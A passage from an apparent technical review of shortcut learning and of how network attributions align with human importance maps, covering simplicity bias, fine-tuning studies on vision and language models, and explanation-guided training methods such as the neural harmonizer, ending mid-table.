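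When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. With a large enough difference in availability, they relied more on the available feature even when it was less predictive. This bias was larger in deeper networks. Linear models had little of it, which fits the logistic example, where scale affects the course of training but not the final solution. One hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a clear bias.

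Their theory helps to explain the difference. They proved that linear units give a very wide network with one hidden layer no bias towards the more available feature. With ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product $a\mu$, where $a$ is the feature's scale and $\mu$ is half the distance between its class averages. For features with bell-shaped distributions and the predictivities and scales of the logistic example, the products would be about 1.6 for the human-important feature and 2.5 for the shortcut, so a ReLU network would favour the shortcut even after training. This is only a rough guide because the proof approximates the ReLU network and assumes that features vary little within each class.

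In pictures, size has a similar effect to scale. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours each helped predict the label. A standard image network, ResNet-18, relied more on the circle when it was larger, even if the square was more predictive. They then trained the same kind of network on Waterbirds pictures in which the bird agreed with the label 99% of the time. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell far more than it would for the best possible classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or removing its colour improved accuracy on those pictures. The effect of size may partly explain why networks rely on backgrounds, which usually fill more of a photograph than the object does.

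### What an untrained network can already decode

Availability also depends on the network, and can partly be measured before training. Hermann and Lampinen made pictures that each had one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. Probes on untrained networks identified colour best, then shape, then texture. The researchers then trained networks on pictures where either of two properties was enough to determine the correct label. The order stayed the same after training. When colour and shape were paired, colour was much easier to decode, and when shape and texture were paired, shape was easier to decode.

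Training also made some useful information harder to decode. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, shape became less decodable in some layers of AlexNet than it had been at random initialisation. In other images, one feature always predicted the label and a second predicted it only some of the time. Networks generally kept or suppressed the second feature, and the amount of suppression barely changed with that feature's correlation with the label until the correlation was very high.

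In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen tested reliance instead of decodability by making one feature uninformative at test time. The inputs were strings of 32 zeros and ones. One half contained an easy feature that a single linear layer could read, and the other half contained a hard feature that required a nonlinear calculation. The hard feature predicted the label 90% of the time. The network relied on it when the easy feature was a poor predictor, but relied on the easy feature instead once that feature was right 80% of the time. There were only 256 training examples, so memorising the exceptions to the easy feature may have been easier than learning the hard one.

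They also compared the networks' internal activity on the same pictures. A network trained on one property resembled an untrained network more than it resembled a network trained on a different property. Much of a trained network's internal structure can therefore come from its random initialisation, which is another reason to use that initialisation as a reference.

The preference for easy features isn't an unavoidable result of gradient descent. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports that, on pictures combining a digit with a photograph, changing only the activation function (the curve that each unit applies to its input) could steer networks towards either half. The steering was incomplete, because accuracy on the photographs stayed below that of a network trained on photographs with unambiguous labels.

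It isn't clear whether networks learn simple features early because they are simple or because they are common. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more research on how models change during training, reviews evidence that image networks learn differences between class averages before more complicated statistics. Similarly, language models' predictions first follow the frequencies of single words, and the models also learn about pairs of neighbouring words early. But the paper points out that networks might be learning the most common patterns first, and that these patterns may happen to be simple in natural data. Experiments that vary simplicity and frequency separately would be needed to distinguish these explanations.

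### How data and noise affect the switch

The amount of training data can decide which feature a network ends up using. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as finding the shortest description of the labels. Using a rule costs $L$ bits to describe the rule, plus an average of $D$ bits for each label to correct its predictions. With $N$ examples the total is $L + ND$, so a more complex but more accurate rule becomes the cheaper one when

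$$N > \frac{L_{\text{complex}} - L_{\text{simple}}}{D_{\text{simple}} - D_{\text{complex}}}$$

A feature that predicts the label correctly 80% of the time leaves 0.72 bits per label to correct, while one that is correct 95% of the time leaves 0.29 bits. If the more accurate feature takes 1,000 more bits to describe, the switch to it should come at about 2,300 examples.

One test of this theory used networks trained to tell low digits from high ones in pictures of handwritten digits, with colour as a simple shortcut. Each network was trained on a different amount of data. Its reliance on a feature was measured by shuffling that feature among the test pictures and recording the drop in accuracy. With more training data, reliance moved from colour to the shape of the digit. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across all settings, although the networks switched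 gradually and the theory predicts a sudden change.

The prediction depends partly on the networks' behaviour, because Marty and colleagues estimated each rule's length from how quickly a network learned it when only that feature was informative. So the result mainly shows that learning curves for single features predict which feature a network will use when all are present. That is still useful for choosing how much data to collect.

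More training data can move a network away from the feature that matters to humans. In one set of pictures, small watermarks predicted the label better than the digits did, but a network had to learn many arbitrary patterns to use them. Networks relied on the digits most when trained on a medium amount of data. With more data, they began to use the watermarks and relied less on the digits.

Noise in the pictures can have the opposite effect to more data. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks on digits whose colour matched the label 90% of the time. Differences between colour groups accounted for 25% of the variance in the pictures, and differences between digit groups for 17%. As in the logistic example, the networks relied mainly on colour early in training and on the digit later. When random noise was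 added to the pictures, they relied mainly on colour for longer, even though the noise carried no information about the label.

They also argue that computing each update from a small random batch, rather than the whole training set, helps a network shift from colour to the digit. Their proof assumes that separate parts of the network handle colour and digit. In their experiments, smaller batches led to less shortcut bias. In one comparison, the network trained on batches of 128 scored 98.1% on new pictures, and the one trained on the full set scored 97.1%. Colour and label were linked in these pictures as they were in the training set, so a network using colour alone would score only about 90%. Both networks must therefore have used the digit a great deal, but we can infer little from the one-point gap about how much they still relied on colour.

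### When do attributions stop changing?

To see when such shifts happen in a real training run, researchers can compute attributions at every checkpoint. In *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, Dhayalkar does this for language models during fine-tuning. If $\tilde a_t(x)$ is the list of each word's share of the attribution on the text $x$ after epoch $t$ (one epoch is a full pass through the training data), the **explanation drift** is

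$$D_t = \text{mean over } x \text{ of } \big[1 - \rho\big(\tilde a_t(x),\,\tilde a_{t-1}(x)\big)\big]$$

where $\rho$ is the rank correlation. A drift of zero means that the words kept the same order of importance. The **reasoning stabilization point** is the first epoch at which the average drift over a short window, here that epoch and the next, is no higher than a threshold. Dhayalkar set the threshold at the median drift of the same run.

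The experiments used two small language models, DistilBERT and MiniLM, and two tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, and deciding whether a sentence answers a question. Each model trained for five epochs, with three random seeds per task. Attributions were calculated by multiplying the gradient for the correct label by the input, on the same 500 validation examples each time. The stabilization point was epoch 3 in every run. Peak accuracy was only 0.2 to 1.0 percentage points higher than accuracy at that epoch, and Dhayalkar concludes that the evidence the models use settles early.

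The constant result is much weaker evidence than it seems. Five epochs give only four drift values, and the median of four values is the average of the middle two. If drift falls at every step, the middle two are those for epochs 3 and 4, so their average equals the threshold and the rule must choose epoch 3. Some invented drift values show the problem:

| Drift at epochs 2, 3, 4, 5 | Threshold | Stabilization point |
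|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 0.40, 0.39, 0.38, 0.37 | 0.385 | 3 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.25 | 2 |

In the second row, the attributions change almost as much at the end as at the beginning. In the third, they change faster and faster, yet the rule still gives a stabilization point. We would therefore expect the epoch-3 result from any steady fall in drift, whether or not the attributions had settled. A longer run with a fixed threshold would be a better test. The drift values also start with the change from epoch 1 to epoch 2, so they leave out the first epoch, when the attributions may have moved furthest from the pretrained model's.

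In the second experiment, Dhayalkar planted a shortcut by adding a made-up word linked to the label at the start of 80% of the training texts, but left the validation texts unchanged. On 200 of the marked training texts, the planted word's share of the attribution peaked near epoch 3 while validation accuracy remained high. Peak validation accuracy was 1.3 to 4.4 points lower than in the runs without planted words, but someone who had trained only the affected model would have had no clean run to compare it with.

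The rise and fall in the shortcut's share of the attribution is roughly what we would expect from the logistic example. The texts without a planted word may have had the same effect as the shortcut's mistakes in that example, since the model could classify them only from the rest of the text. The attributions alone can't confirm this, because a planted word's share may change without an equal change in how much the model relies on it.

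## Does ordinary task training move networks towards human-important features?

In ordinary task training, a network learns from inputs and correct answers, with no data on which features people consider important. But the features that matter to people often predict the label well, so training might move the network towards them anyway. A few studies have tested this by scoring the same model before and after training, but most have compared trained networks with one another.

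### Eighty-four finished networks

In 2022, Fel and colleagues compared people with 84 networks that classify ImageNet photographs. These included vision transformers, convolutional networks (which slide small filters over the image), and 13 networks trained to withstand noise or adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes chosen to cause mistakes. The researchers used input gradients as attributions and scored alignment as the rank correlation between these attributions and ClickMe maps, as a percentage of the human ceiling.

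The best-aligned network, DenseNet121, reached 38%, a raw correlation of about 0.25. Alignment tended to fall as accuracy rose beyond DenseNet121's. ConvNeXt, the most accurate network, classified 85.8% of the photographs correctly but reached only 22%. BagNet33, which classifies from small patches, also reached 22%, with an accuracy of 63%. Half of the 84 networks scored no higher than the average ClickMe map.

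Fel and colleagues offer two explanations for the decline, which they consider equally likely. The most accurate networks may now be better than people at the task and use evidence that people don't, or they may exploit shortcuts in ImageNet.

This is a trend across designs, and a single network could change in the opposite direction during its own training. The final scores of 38% and 22% fit both of these invented histories:

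| | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| History A, DenseNet121 | 10% | 38% | +28 |
| History A, ConvNeXt | 10% | 22% | +12 |
| History B, DenseNet121 | 45% | 38% | −7 |
| History B, ConvNeXt | 45% | 22% | −23 |

Training moves both networks towards the features that matter to people in history A and away from them in history B. The 84 networks also differ in architecture, training data and training method, so the trend can't show which of these lowered the scores.

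The attribution method could explain some of the decline too. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, and noise lowers a correlation even if the network relies on the same regions. If we add unrelated noise to a map, with a variance $v$ times that of the map itself, its correlation with the human map falls from $r$ to

$$r' = \frac{r}{\sqrt{1+v}}$$

With $v = 2$, a score of 38% falls to about 22%. So ConvNeXt could in principle rely on the same regions as DenseNet121 and just have noisier gradients.

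Fel and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't use gradients. They showed 199 people pictures that revealed between 1% and 100% of an object's pixels, starting with those that Clicktionary players had found most important. People had 550 milliseconds to decide whether each picture contained an animal. The networks classified the same pictures, and the researchers compared how people's and networks' accuracy rose as more of the object appeared. Again, more accurate networks tended to resemble people less, and BagNet33 resembled them most. This makes it less likely that noisy gradients explain the whole trend. But the visible parts lay on a background of scrambled noise, and networks may differ in how well they classify such unnatural pictures.

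### The decline since 2022, and adversarial training

In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) repeated the comparison with more networks and with smoothed gradients, which should contain less noise. Alignment with ClickMe rose with accuracy up to an adversarially trained ResNet50, then dropped steeply as accuracy increased further. Adversarial training adds adversarial examples to the training data, so the network learns to answer correctly despite the tiny changes.

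That network had the highest alignment of all. Linsley and colleagues write that it captured about 50% of the variance in the human maps. It isn't clear how this compares with DenseNet121's 38%, which is a correlation divided by the human ceiling. If the 50% is a squared correlation, the correlation would be 0.71, above the ceiling of 0.66. If it is a percentage of the ceiling, the correlation would be 0.33.

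The two comparisons gave different results for adversarial training. None of the 13 robust networks in the 2022 comparison scored higher than DenseNet121, which had ordinary training. The two studies used different sets of networks, and smoothing the gradients may also have changed the ranking.

One would also expect adversarial training to raise gradient-based scores in particular, because it teaches the network not to change its answer when pixels change slightly, and the gradient measures this sensitivity. A network could therefore end up with cleaner gradients and a higher score while relying on much the same regions as before. To estimate the effect properly, one would train the same ResNet50 with and without adversarial examples and compare the two by covering image regions as well as by gradients.

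Linsley and colleagues looked for design choices associated with high alignment. Among networks less accurate than the adversarially trained ResNet50, training data and training methods were significantly related to alignment. Among the more accurate networks, these relationships disappeared. The analysis therefore doesn't tie the lower alignment of the most accurate networks to any particular kind of training.

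The same paper reports a similar rise and fall in how well networks' internal activity predicts the responses of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a part of the monkey brain involved in recognising objects. The turning point came at about 70% accuracy on ImageNet. Gradient noise can't explain this result, because the comparison doesn't use attributions. But a network's internal activity could become less like a monkey's brain activity even if the network still relied on the same parts of the image.

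### One network with eleven objectives

Chang Ortega and colleagues avoided the problem of comparing different designs by keeping the architecture and data fixed and changing only the training objective. If $S_y(x)$ is the network's score for class $y$ on image $x$, the same scores define two probabilities:

$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{S_y(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x)}} \qquad\qquad p(x) \propto \sum_k e^{S_k(x)}$$

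The probability on the left is the usual one for a classifier, and discriminative training raises it for the correct class. The one on the right says how plausible the image itself is, and generative training raises it for real images compared with images that the model generates. The researchers combined the two objectives with a weight $\alpha$:

$$\text{objective} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_D + \alpha\, c\,\mathcal{L}_G$$

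Here $\mathcal{L}_D$ is the average log-probability of the correct label, $\mathcal{L}_G$ is the average log-probability of the image, and $c$ rescales the generative term so that both terms influence the parameters to a similar degree. They trained versions with $\alpha$ from 0 (purely discriminative) to 1 (purely generative) in steps of 0.1.

Alignment with ClickMe was highest at $\alpha = 0.3$ and lower at both ends of the range. The versions differ only in their objective, so differences between their final scores reflect the objective, apart from random variation in their starting weights. This is better evidence about training than any trend across 84 designs. It suggests that adding a moderate generative objective to ordinary classification training moves a network towards the features that matter to people, and that adding too much moves it back.

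The study also includes a baseline that is close to untrained. To save computation, the ImageNet versions worked on compressed images from a pretrained autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them. The baseline used this autoencoder without further training and consistently scored below the versions with mixed objectives, so their training seems to have raised alignment.

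Cleaner maps could again explain part of the improvement. Chang Ortega and colleagues describe the purely discriminative network's maps as diffuse and fragmented, and those at $\alpha = 0.3$ as sharper around the object. They also cite work showing that blurring a discriminative model's inputs can partly reproduce generative models' apparent advantage on some comparisons with people.

Another of their tests measured behaviour without using attributions. The pictures combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People choose the shape about 96% of the time. The networks chose it more often as $\alpha$ increased, and the best mixed versions chose it nearly 70% of the time, so the generative objective does appear to change what the networks rely on. But reliance on shape kept increasing after agreement with ClickMe had begun to fall, so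 whether a network has become more human-like depends on which human behaviour it is compared with. The researchers suggest that ClickMe favours a more discriminative network because players look for features that separate categories, though they say they came up with this explanation after seeing the results.

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models take both images and text as input, and recent comparisons of them with people mostly use gaze. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) asked models which locations they would examine to find a target or to remember the scene. The locations that Qwen, one of the models, gave for remembering the scene had an average correlation of 0.48 with where people looked when they had the same goal, and 0.35 with where they looked when searching. In *UIGaze*, Song, Lee and Seo (2026) asked nine models to predict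 where 62 people had looked on 1,980 screenshots of websites, apps and posters. Agreement was moderate, and was higher for longer viewing times.

These results show that the models contain some information about human gaze, even without being trained to predict it. They are weak evidence about which features the models use, because a model can correctly predict that people will look at a face and then use the background to answer a question.

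Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, used the models' attention weights instead. They trained four captioning models on the same data. Each combined an image encoder, either a convolutional network or a vision transformer, with a decoder that writes the caption, either a transformer or an LSTM (an older type of network that keeps a running summary of the text so far). They recorded the gaze of 49 people who looked at 200 photographs and either described the scene or said what a person in it was paying attention to.

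The table gives the results for describing the scene as percentages of the human ceiling. The last column shows what remained after the researchers statistically removed the effect of a centre map, the average of where people looked in the other photographs. Molmo and Qwen3.5 are much larger models that other organisations trained.

| Model | Agreement with gaze | Without the centre effect |
|---|---|---|
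| Convolutional encoder, LSTM decoder | 89% | 54% |
| Convolutional encoder, transformer decoder | 61% | 48% |
| Vision transformer, LSTM decoder | 83% | 63% |
| Vision transformer, transformer decoder | 48% | 36% |
| Molmo | 94% | 89% |
| Qwen3.5 | 66% | 32% |
| Centre map alone | 94% | −3% |

The four models were trained on the same data with the same objective, yet their scores ranged from 48% to 89%. Architecture alone can therefore produce differences larger than the gap between DenseNet121 and ConvNeXt, which is another reason not to attribute a trend across architectures to training.

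The high percentages also overstate how closely the models match people. An agreement of 89% in this study is a raw correlation of 0.22, slightly lower than DenseNet121's 0.25, which counted as only 38%. The percentages differ because the ceiling here is the average correlation between two single participants (0.25 for describing the scene), while the ClickMe ceiling compares averages over groups of players. Rank correlation also doesn't penalise the LSTM decoders for spreading their attention almost evenly over the image, covering the equivalent of 195 of 196 patches, whereas people concentrated on about 26.

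Removing the centre effect shrinks the LSTM decoder's lead over the transformer decoder from 28 percentage points to 6 when both use a convolutional encoder, and the difference is no longer statistically significant. Molmo keeps nearly all of its agreement with gaze, while Qwen3.5 loses half. Both are large, extensively trained models, so size and amount of training alone don't determine agreement.

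Christian and colleagues also fine-tuned the scene-describing models on captions about what people in the photographs were paying attention to. With a transformer decoder, agreement between the model and human gaze maps was higher on this second task, by 13 points for the convolutional encoder and 9 for the vision transformer. But the gaze data also came from the second task, so both the model and the human map had changed, and the difference doesn't measure a change in the model's alignment.

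Their review of earlier work includes one comparison that does isolate the type of training. Yamamoto and colleagues found in 2025 that attention in vision transformers resembled human gaze after self-supervised training, in which a network learns from images without labels, but not when the same architecture was trained on labels. Like the result at $\alpha = 0.3$, this suggests that learning only to predict labels isn't the best way to get human-like features. The review also cites evidence that gradients are better than attention weights at predicting where people look, so results from the two methods may conflict even for the same network.

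### BERT before and after fine-tuning

Researchers have scored the same language model before and after training. *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?* (Brandl, Eberle and colleagues, 2022) compared BERT with the eye movements of 12 people. The participants read 400 sentences from film reviews to judge whether each was positive, and 407 sentences from Wikipedia to find relations between entities such as people and places. The study measured a word's importance to humans by the total time they spent looking at it.

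The researchers calculated attributions in two ways. One was the average attention weight in the last layer. The other was attention flow, which treats the attention weights as the capacities of pipes between words in successive layers and calculates how much could flow from each input word to the top. They then fine-tuned a smaller and a larger version of BERT on each task. These are the rank correlations with reading times before and after:

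| Model and method | Film reviews | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller BERT, attention flow | 0.62 → 0.62 | 0.56 → 0.56 |
| Larger BERT, attention flow | 0.63 → 0.63 | 0.55 → 0.55 |
| Smaller BERT, last layer | 0.14 → 0.09 | 0.11 → 0.10 |
| Larger BERT, last layer | 0.20 → 0.11 | 0.14 → −0.05 |

By attention flow, fine-tuning changed nothing. By last-layer attention, agreement fell in all four cases, though it had been low to begin with.

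The unchanged scores may have more to do with attention flow than with BERT. The smallest attention weights limit the flow, so it depends on the whole stack of layers, while fine-tuning mainly changes the later ones. Attention flow calculated from the first layer gave almost the same correlations as from the last, so the method may also fail to detect what fine-tuning did. Attention flow was also worse than two simpler networks' attributions at finding the words that fine-tuned BERT needed to reach the right answer.

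Reading times are also a poor guide to which words matter for the task. People look longer at rare words, and ranking words by rarity gave a correlation with reading times of 0.66 on the film reviews, higher than BERT's. The researchers also had reading times for 48 Wikipedia sentences, both from people reading with the task in mind and from people reading normally. Before fine-tuning, the smaller BERT's attention flow correlated at 0.62 with task reading and 0.69 with normal reading. Afterwards the figures were 0.61 and 0.67, so fine-tuning did not move it towards the way people read for the task.

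### Larger language models before and after fine-tuning

In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues identified human-important features from the words that annotators had highlighted as the reason for the correct label. They fine-tuned three language models with seven or eight billion parameters on three tasks. One task was to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. If the first describes five children playing and the second describes ten, annotators highlight "five" and "ten". The other tasks were checking a claim against evidence and identifying a medical worker's occupation from a short biography.

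For each text, the researchers selected the words with the largest gradients for the correct label, taking as many words as the annotators had highlighted. The alignment score is the percentage of these selected words that the annotators had also highlighted. Random selection scores 26.5 on the inference task, 33.9 on fact-checking and 22.0 on biographies.

They also masked words and counted how often the model's answer changed, which tests reliance more directly. The table shows both measures before and after fine-tuning.

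| Task and model | Gradient alignment | Answers changed by masking highlighted words | Answers changed by masking random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, Mistral | 46.5 → 49.7 | 0.7% → 50.0% | 0.3% → 27.0% |
| Inference, Llama 2 | 34.9 → 46.6 | 1.0% → 50.0% | 1.3% → 26.7% |
| Inference, Llama 3 | 41.4 → 44.6 | 24.0% → 51.0% | 18.0% → 28.3% |
| Fact-checking, Mistral | 38.0 → 40.4 | 1.7% → 18.7% | 12.2% → 5.0% |
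| Fact-checking, Llama 2 | 30.5 → 38.5 | 0.0% → 14.3% | 3.3% → 7.0% |
| Fact-checking, Llama 3 | 34.3 → 35.6 | 1.3% → 18.0% | 12.7% → 8.7% |
| Biographies, Mistral | 40.8 → 46.9 | 44.0% → 14.2% | 5.5% → 2.7% |
| Biographies, Llama 2 | 36.5 → 34.1 | 50.5% → 20.4% | 15.9% → 5.3% |
| Biographies, Llama 3 | 39.7 → 41.7 | 40.5% → 22.3% | 4.5% → 0.9% |

Gradient alignment rose in eight of the nine cases. Multiplying the gradient by the input gave the same pattern, and the average gain across both methods was 3.8 points.

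On the inference task, the masking results agree with the gradients. After fine-tuning, masking the highlighted words changed about half of the answers, roughly twice as many as masking random words. Before fine-tuning, neither kind of masking had much effect on Mistral or Llama 2. This is good evidence that ordinary task training, without data on human importance, made these models rely on words that people consider important.

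But before fine-tuning, these models were only 31% to 38% accurate on the inference task, where guessing would give about 33%. Both Llama models answered that the second sentence follows from the first in over 80% of cases. For Mistral and Llama 2, masking the entire text changed less than 2% of the answers. Much of the gain in alignment may therefore come from the models starting to use the text at all. On fact-checking, Llama 2's gradient alignment started below the random level, so some of its 8-point gain only brought it up to that level.

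The biographies are a better test of what training does to a model that can already do the task, since accuracy before fine-tuning was 83% to 90%. Here the two measures conflict. Gradient alignment rose for Mistral and Llama 3, but masking the highlighted words changed far fewer answers than it did before fine-tuning. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the models learned to use additional cues in the rest of the text and so needed the highlighted words less. The models may also have become more confident, in which case masking the same words could lower the correct answer's score just as much without changing the model's answer. In addition, only about 100 biographies have highlighted words.

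The researchers also tracked accuracy and alignment over the ten epochs of fine-tuning. With alignment measured by gradient times input, the two correlated at 0.70 to 0.97 on fact-checking. On biographies, where accuracy had little room to rise, the correlations were between −0.09 and 0.61. The high values don't show that better accuracy comes from using human-important words, because any two quantities that rise during training will correlate.

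The choice of method could explain part of the disagreement with the BERT results. In the same nine cases, alignment calculated from attention weights rose by only 1.6 points on average, less than half the gain for gradients. When the researchers asked the models to list a given number of important words, alignment fell by 1.6 points on average. For Llama 3 on the inference task, this alignment fell by 13.0 points, while gradient alignment rose by 3.2.

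### Which kinds of training raised alignment

The table below combines these results with those for the control model that Sarch and colleagues trained without gaze data and the X-ray vision transformers of Stefani and colleagues. The sizes are comparable only within a row, because the studies use different scores.

| Training | Compared with | Difference in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning language models on inference | Same models before | +2.3 to +11.6 points (gradient methods) |
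| Fine-tuning language models on fact-checking | Same models before | +1.0 to +8.0 points (gradient methods) |
| Fine-tuning language models on biographies | Same models before | −2.5 to +6.2 points (gradient methods) |
| Fine-tuning BERT | Same model before | 0.00 (attention flow), −0.01 to −0.19 (last layer) |
| Visual reasoning without gaze data | Same model before | +0.53 bits per fixation |
| Fully fine-tuning on X-rays | Same network with most parameters fixed | +0.20 (Pearson), −0.17 (Jensen-Shannon) |
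| Adding a moderate generative objective | Same network, classification only | Higher, with a peak at $\alpha = 0.3$ |
| Purely generative training | Same network at $\alpha = 0.3$ | Lower |
| Adversarial training | Other finished networks | Highest score in 2025, but not in 2022 |
| Designs more accurate than DenseNet121 | DenseNet121 | Lower, by 16 points for ConvNeXt |

Ordinary training can clearly raise alignment, especially when the model could hardly do the task before. There is no good evidence that it does so reliably once a model is competent, and results on the biographies suggest that further training can make a model less dependent on the words people would choose. Even where alignment rose, it remained far from complete. For every model and task, the words with the largest gradients after fine-tuning included, on average, fewer than half of the words annotators had highlighted.

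## What happens when networks are trained to match human importance maps?

When a network learns only from correct answers, any agreement with people is a by-product. Researchers can also train for agreement directly. In explanation-guided training, the loss (the number that training reduces) includes a penalty for attributions that disagree with a human importance map:

$$\text{loss} = \text{task error} + \lambda\cdot\text{disagreement}(a,h)$$

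Here $a$ is the network's attributions, $h$ is the human map, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on disagreement between them. The attribution method's output must change smoothly with the network's parameters. Input gradients are a common choice.

Training a network to match human importance maps should raise its alignment score, because the training rewards nearly the same thing that the score measures. A higher score alone doesn't show that the network learned anything from the human maps, or that its answers now depend on different features.

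### Penalising the wrong features

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced a version that several later methods build on. People mark the features that should not matter, such as a watermark, with $m_i = 1$ and leave the rest at 0. The penalty for one input is

$$\sum_i\Big(m_i\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\sum_k\log p_k(x)\Big)^2$$

where $p_k$ is the network's probability for class $k$. The penalty discourages sensitivity to the marked features and leaves the others alone. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the wrong gradients instead of enlarging the right ones because nobody knows in advance how large a right gradient should be. A confident network can have small gradients even for features it uses.

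A network could also lower a penalty on the gradient of a class probability just by becoming more confident. Suppose there are two classes, $S$ is the difference between their scores, and $p$ is the probability of the first. The gradient of $p$ is $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of $S$, so at $p = 0.99$ it is about 1% as large. The gradient of the summed log-probabilities is $(1-2p)$ times the gradient of $S$, which is still 98% as large at $p = 0.99$. This may be why penalising the gradient of the log-probabilities worked best in their experiments.

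One experiment used handwritten digits with a small grey square in a corner. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. Without the penalty, the network scored 99.6% in training and 55% in the test. With the penalty and the squares marked as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same design reaches on ordinary digits. This is good evidence that the penalty changed what the network relied on, because a network that still used the shade would have made more mistakes.

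In another experiment, two rules classified tiny images equally well. One used the colours of the corner pixels, and the other used the colours of three pixels in the top row. Without a penalty, the network learned the corner rule every time. Penalising its gradients in the corners made it learn the top-row rule instead. This required marking the corners on about 1,000 images, or only 50 if every training batch included marked images.

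The usual way to choose $\lambda$ is to try several values and keep the one with the best accuracy on held-out data. This fails if the held-out data contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues suggest raising $\lambda$ until the two parts of the loss are about the same size. They also point out that if people marked every feature as irrelevant, the penalty would shrink all the gradients, which alone can improve accuracy on new data. A penalty can therefore help for reasons unrelated to which features people marked.

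### The neural harmonizer

After comparing 84 finished networks with people, Fel and colleagues developed a training method, the neural harmonizer, that pulls a network's input gradients towards the ClickMe maps. For each training image that has a human map, it works as follows:

1. Compute the input gradient.
2. Blur and shrink both maps repeatedly, to get a series of coarser versions.
3. In each version, subtract the map's mean and divide by its standard deviation, so that the overall size of the gradients doesn't matter.
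4. Set negative values to zero, which leaves only the regions of above-average importance.
5. Measure the distance between the two maps and add up the distances over all the versions.

The full loss is

$$\lambda_1\sum_{s}\big\|z(P_s(a))^+ - z(P_s(h))^+\big\| + \text{classification error} + \lambda_2\sum_j\theta_j^2$$

where $P_s$ gives the $s$-th version of a map, $z$ standardises it, the plus sign removes negative values, and the $\theta_j$ are the network's parameters. Images without a ClickMe map skip the first term.

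Training with this penalty mostly teaches a network which regions stand out, while the alignment score, a rank correlation, also depends on the order of the other regions. In the earlier example of a dog photograph with five regions, the human map was (0.50, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05) and the network's was (0.80, 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08). After steps 3 and 4, only the face has a nonzero value in either map, 1.90 for people and 2.00 for the network. The distance between the maps is then 0.10, an almost perfect match, although the rank correlation of the original maps is zero.

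Fel and colleagues tested the harmonizer on ClickMe maps of images outside the training set. A vision transformer's alignment rose from 28.7% to 72.6% of the human ceiling, and its accuracy rose by 4%. VGG16 and ResNet50 improved similarly on both measures. EfficientNetB0 became much more aligned, but its accuracy barely rose. Harmonised networks also agreed better with the Clicktionary maps, which come from a different game and different images.

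The harmonised vision transformer must have learned something about individual images to reach 72.6%. Learning only where people usually paint wouldn't have been enough, because the average ClickMe map scored below 38%, the best score among the 84 networks.

Cleaner gradients are harder to rule out as an explanation for the higher score. By the noise formula in the previous section, removing noise with 5.4 times the variance of the underlying map would raise a score from 28.7% to 72.6%, even if the network still relied on the same regions.

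The harmonised networks' behaviour is therefore stronger evidence. In the test of spotting animals in partly hidden pictures, they came closer to people than the trend across the other networks would predict. The vision transformer improved most. It needed less of the object to answer correctly than the unharmonised version, although nothing in its training had rewarded human-like decisions. Cleaner gradients can't explain the result, because this test shows or hides the features themselves.

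The test is not entirely independent of the training, because the pictures revealed the parts that Clicktionary players had chosen, and maps of those choices resemble the ClickMe maps used in training. But revealing those parts is the right way to test whether the network learned to use the parts people consider important.

### What the comparison model needs to share

The baseline for these results was a network trained only to classify. Unlike the harmonised network, it has no gradient penalty, no human data and no link between a map and its image. Other control models can separate the effects of these three differences.

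| Control | What it shares with the real training | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Same training, no penalty | Images, labels, number of steps | Penalty and human data |
| Random maps | The penalty | Any human pattern |
| Shuffled human maps | The penalty and the average human map | The match between map and image |
| Human masks used to edit the images | The human data | The attribution penalty |

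Fel and colleagues also trained ResNet50 and VGG16 with their recipe but without the harmonizer. These networks only matched the published accuracy, so the recipe doesn't explain the gains for those two architectures. Training a network on shuffled ClickMe maps would show how much of the gains came from the maps' content. Similar controls have overturned earlier conclusions about explanation-guided training.

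### Right answers from irrelevant regions

Networks that answer questions about pictures often rely on the question alone. If most training questions that begin with "What sport" have the answer "tennis", a network can answer many of them without the picture. The VQA-CPv2 dataset exposes this reliance because the common answers to such questions differ between its training and test sets.

Two methods, HINT and SCR, had raised accuracy on this test by 8 to 10 points by training networks on human cues. HINT penalises a network if its gradients rank the image regions differently from human attention maps. SCR penalises it if an unimportant region affects the correct answer more than an important one does. The gains seemed to come from the networks learning to use the relevant part of the image.

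Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with cues that pointed to the wrong regions. They made irrelevant cues by subtracting the human importance scores from 1, so the least important regions became the most important, and random cues by drawing the scores at random. The last column of the table shows accuracy on VQAv2, an ordinary dataset where the common answers don't change. In cells with two numbers, the first is for HINT and the second is for SCR.

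| Training | Training accuracy | Test with changed answers | Ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cues | 84.0 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| Human cues | 73.9 / 75.9 | 48.2 / 49.1 | 61.3 / 61.3 |
| Irrelevant cues | 71.2 / 75.7 | 48.0 / 49.2 | 60.3 / 59.1 |
| Random cues | 72.0 / 70.0 | 48.1 / 49.1 | 59.5 / 61.4 |
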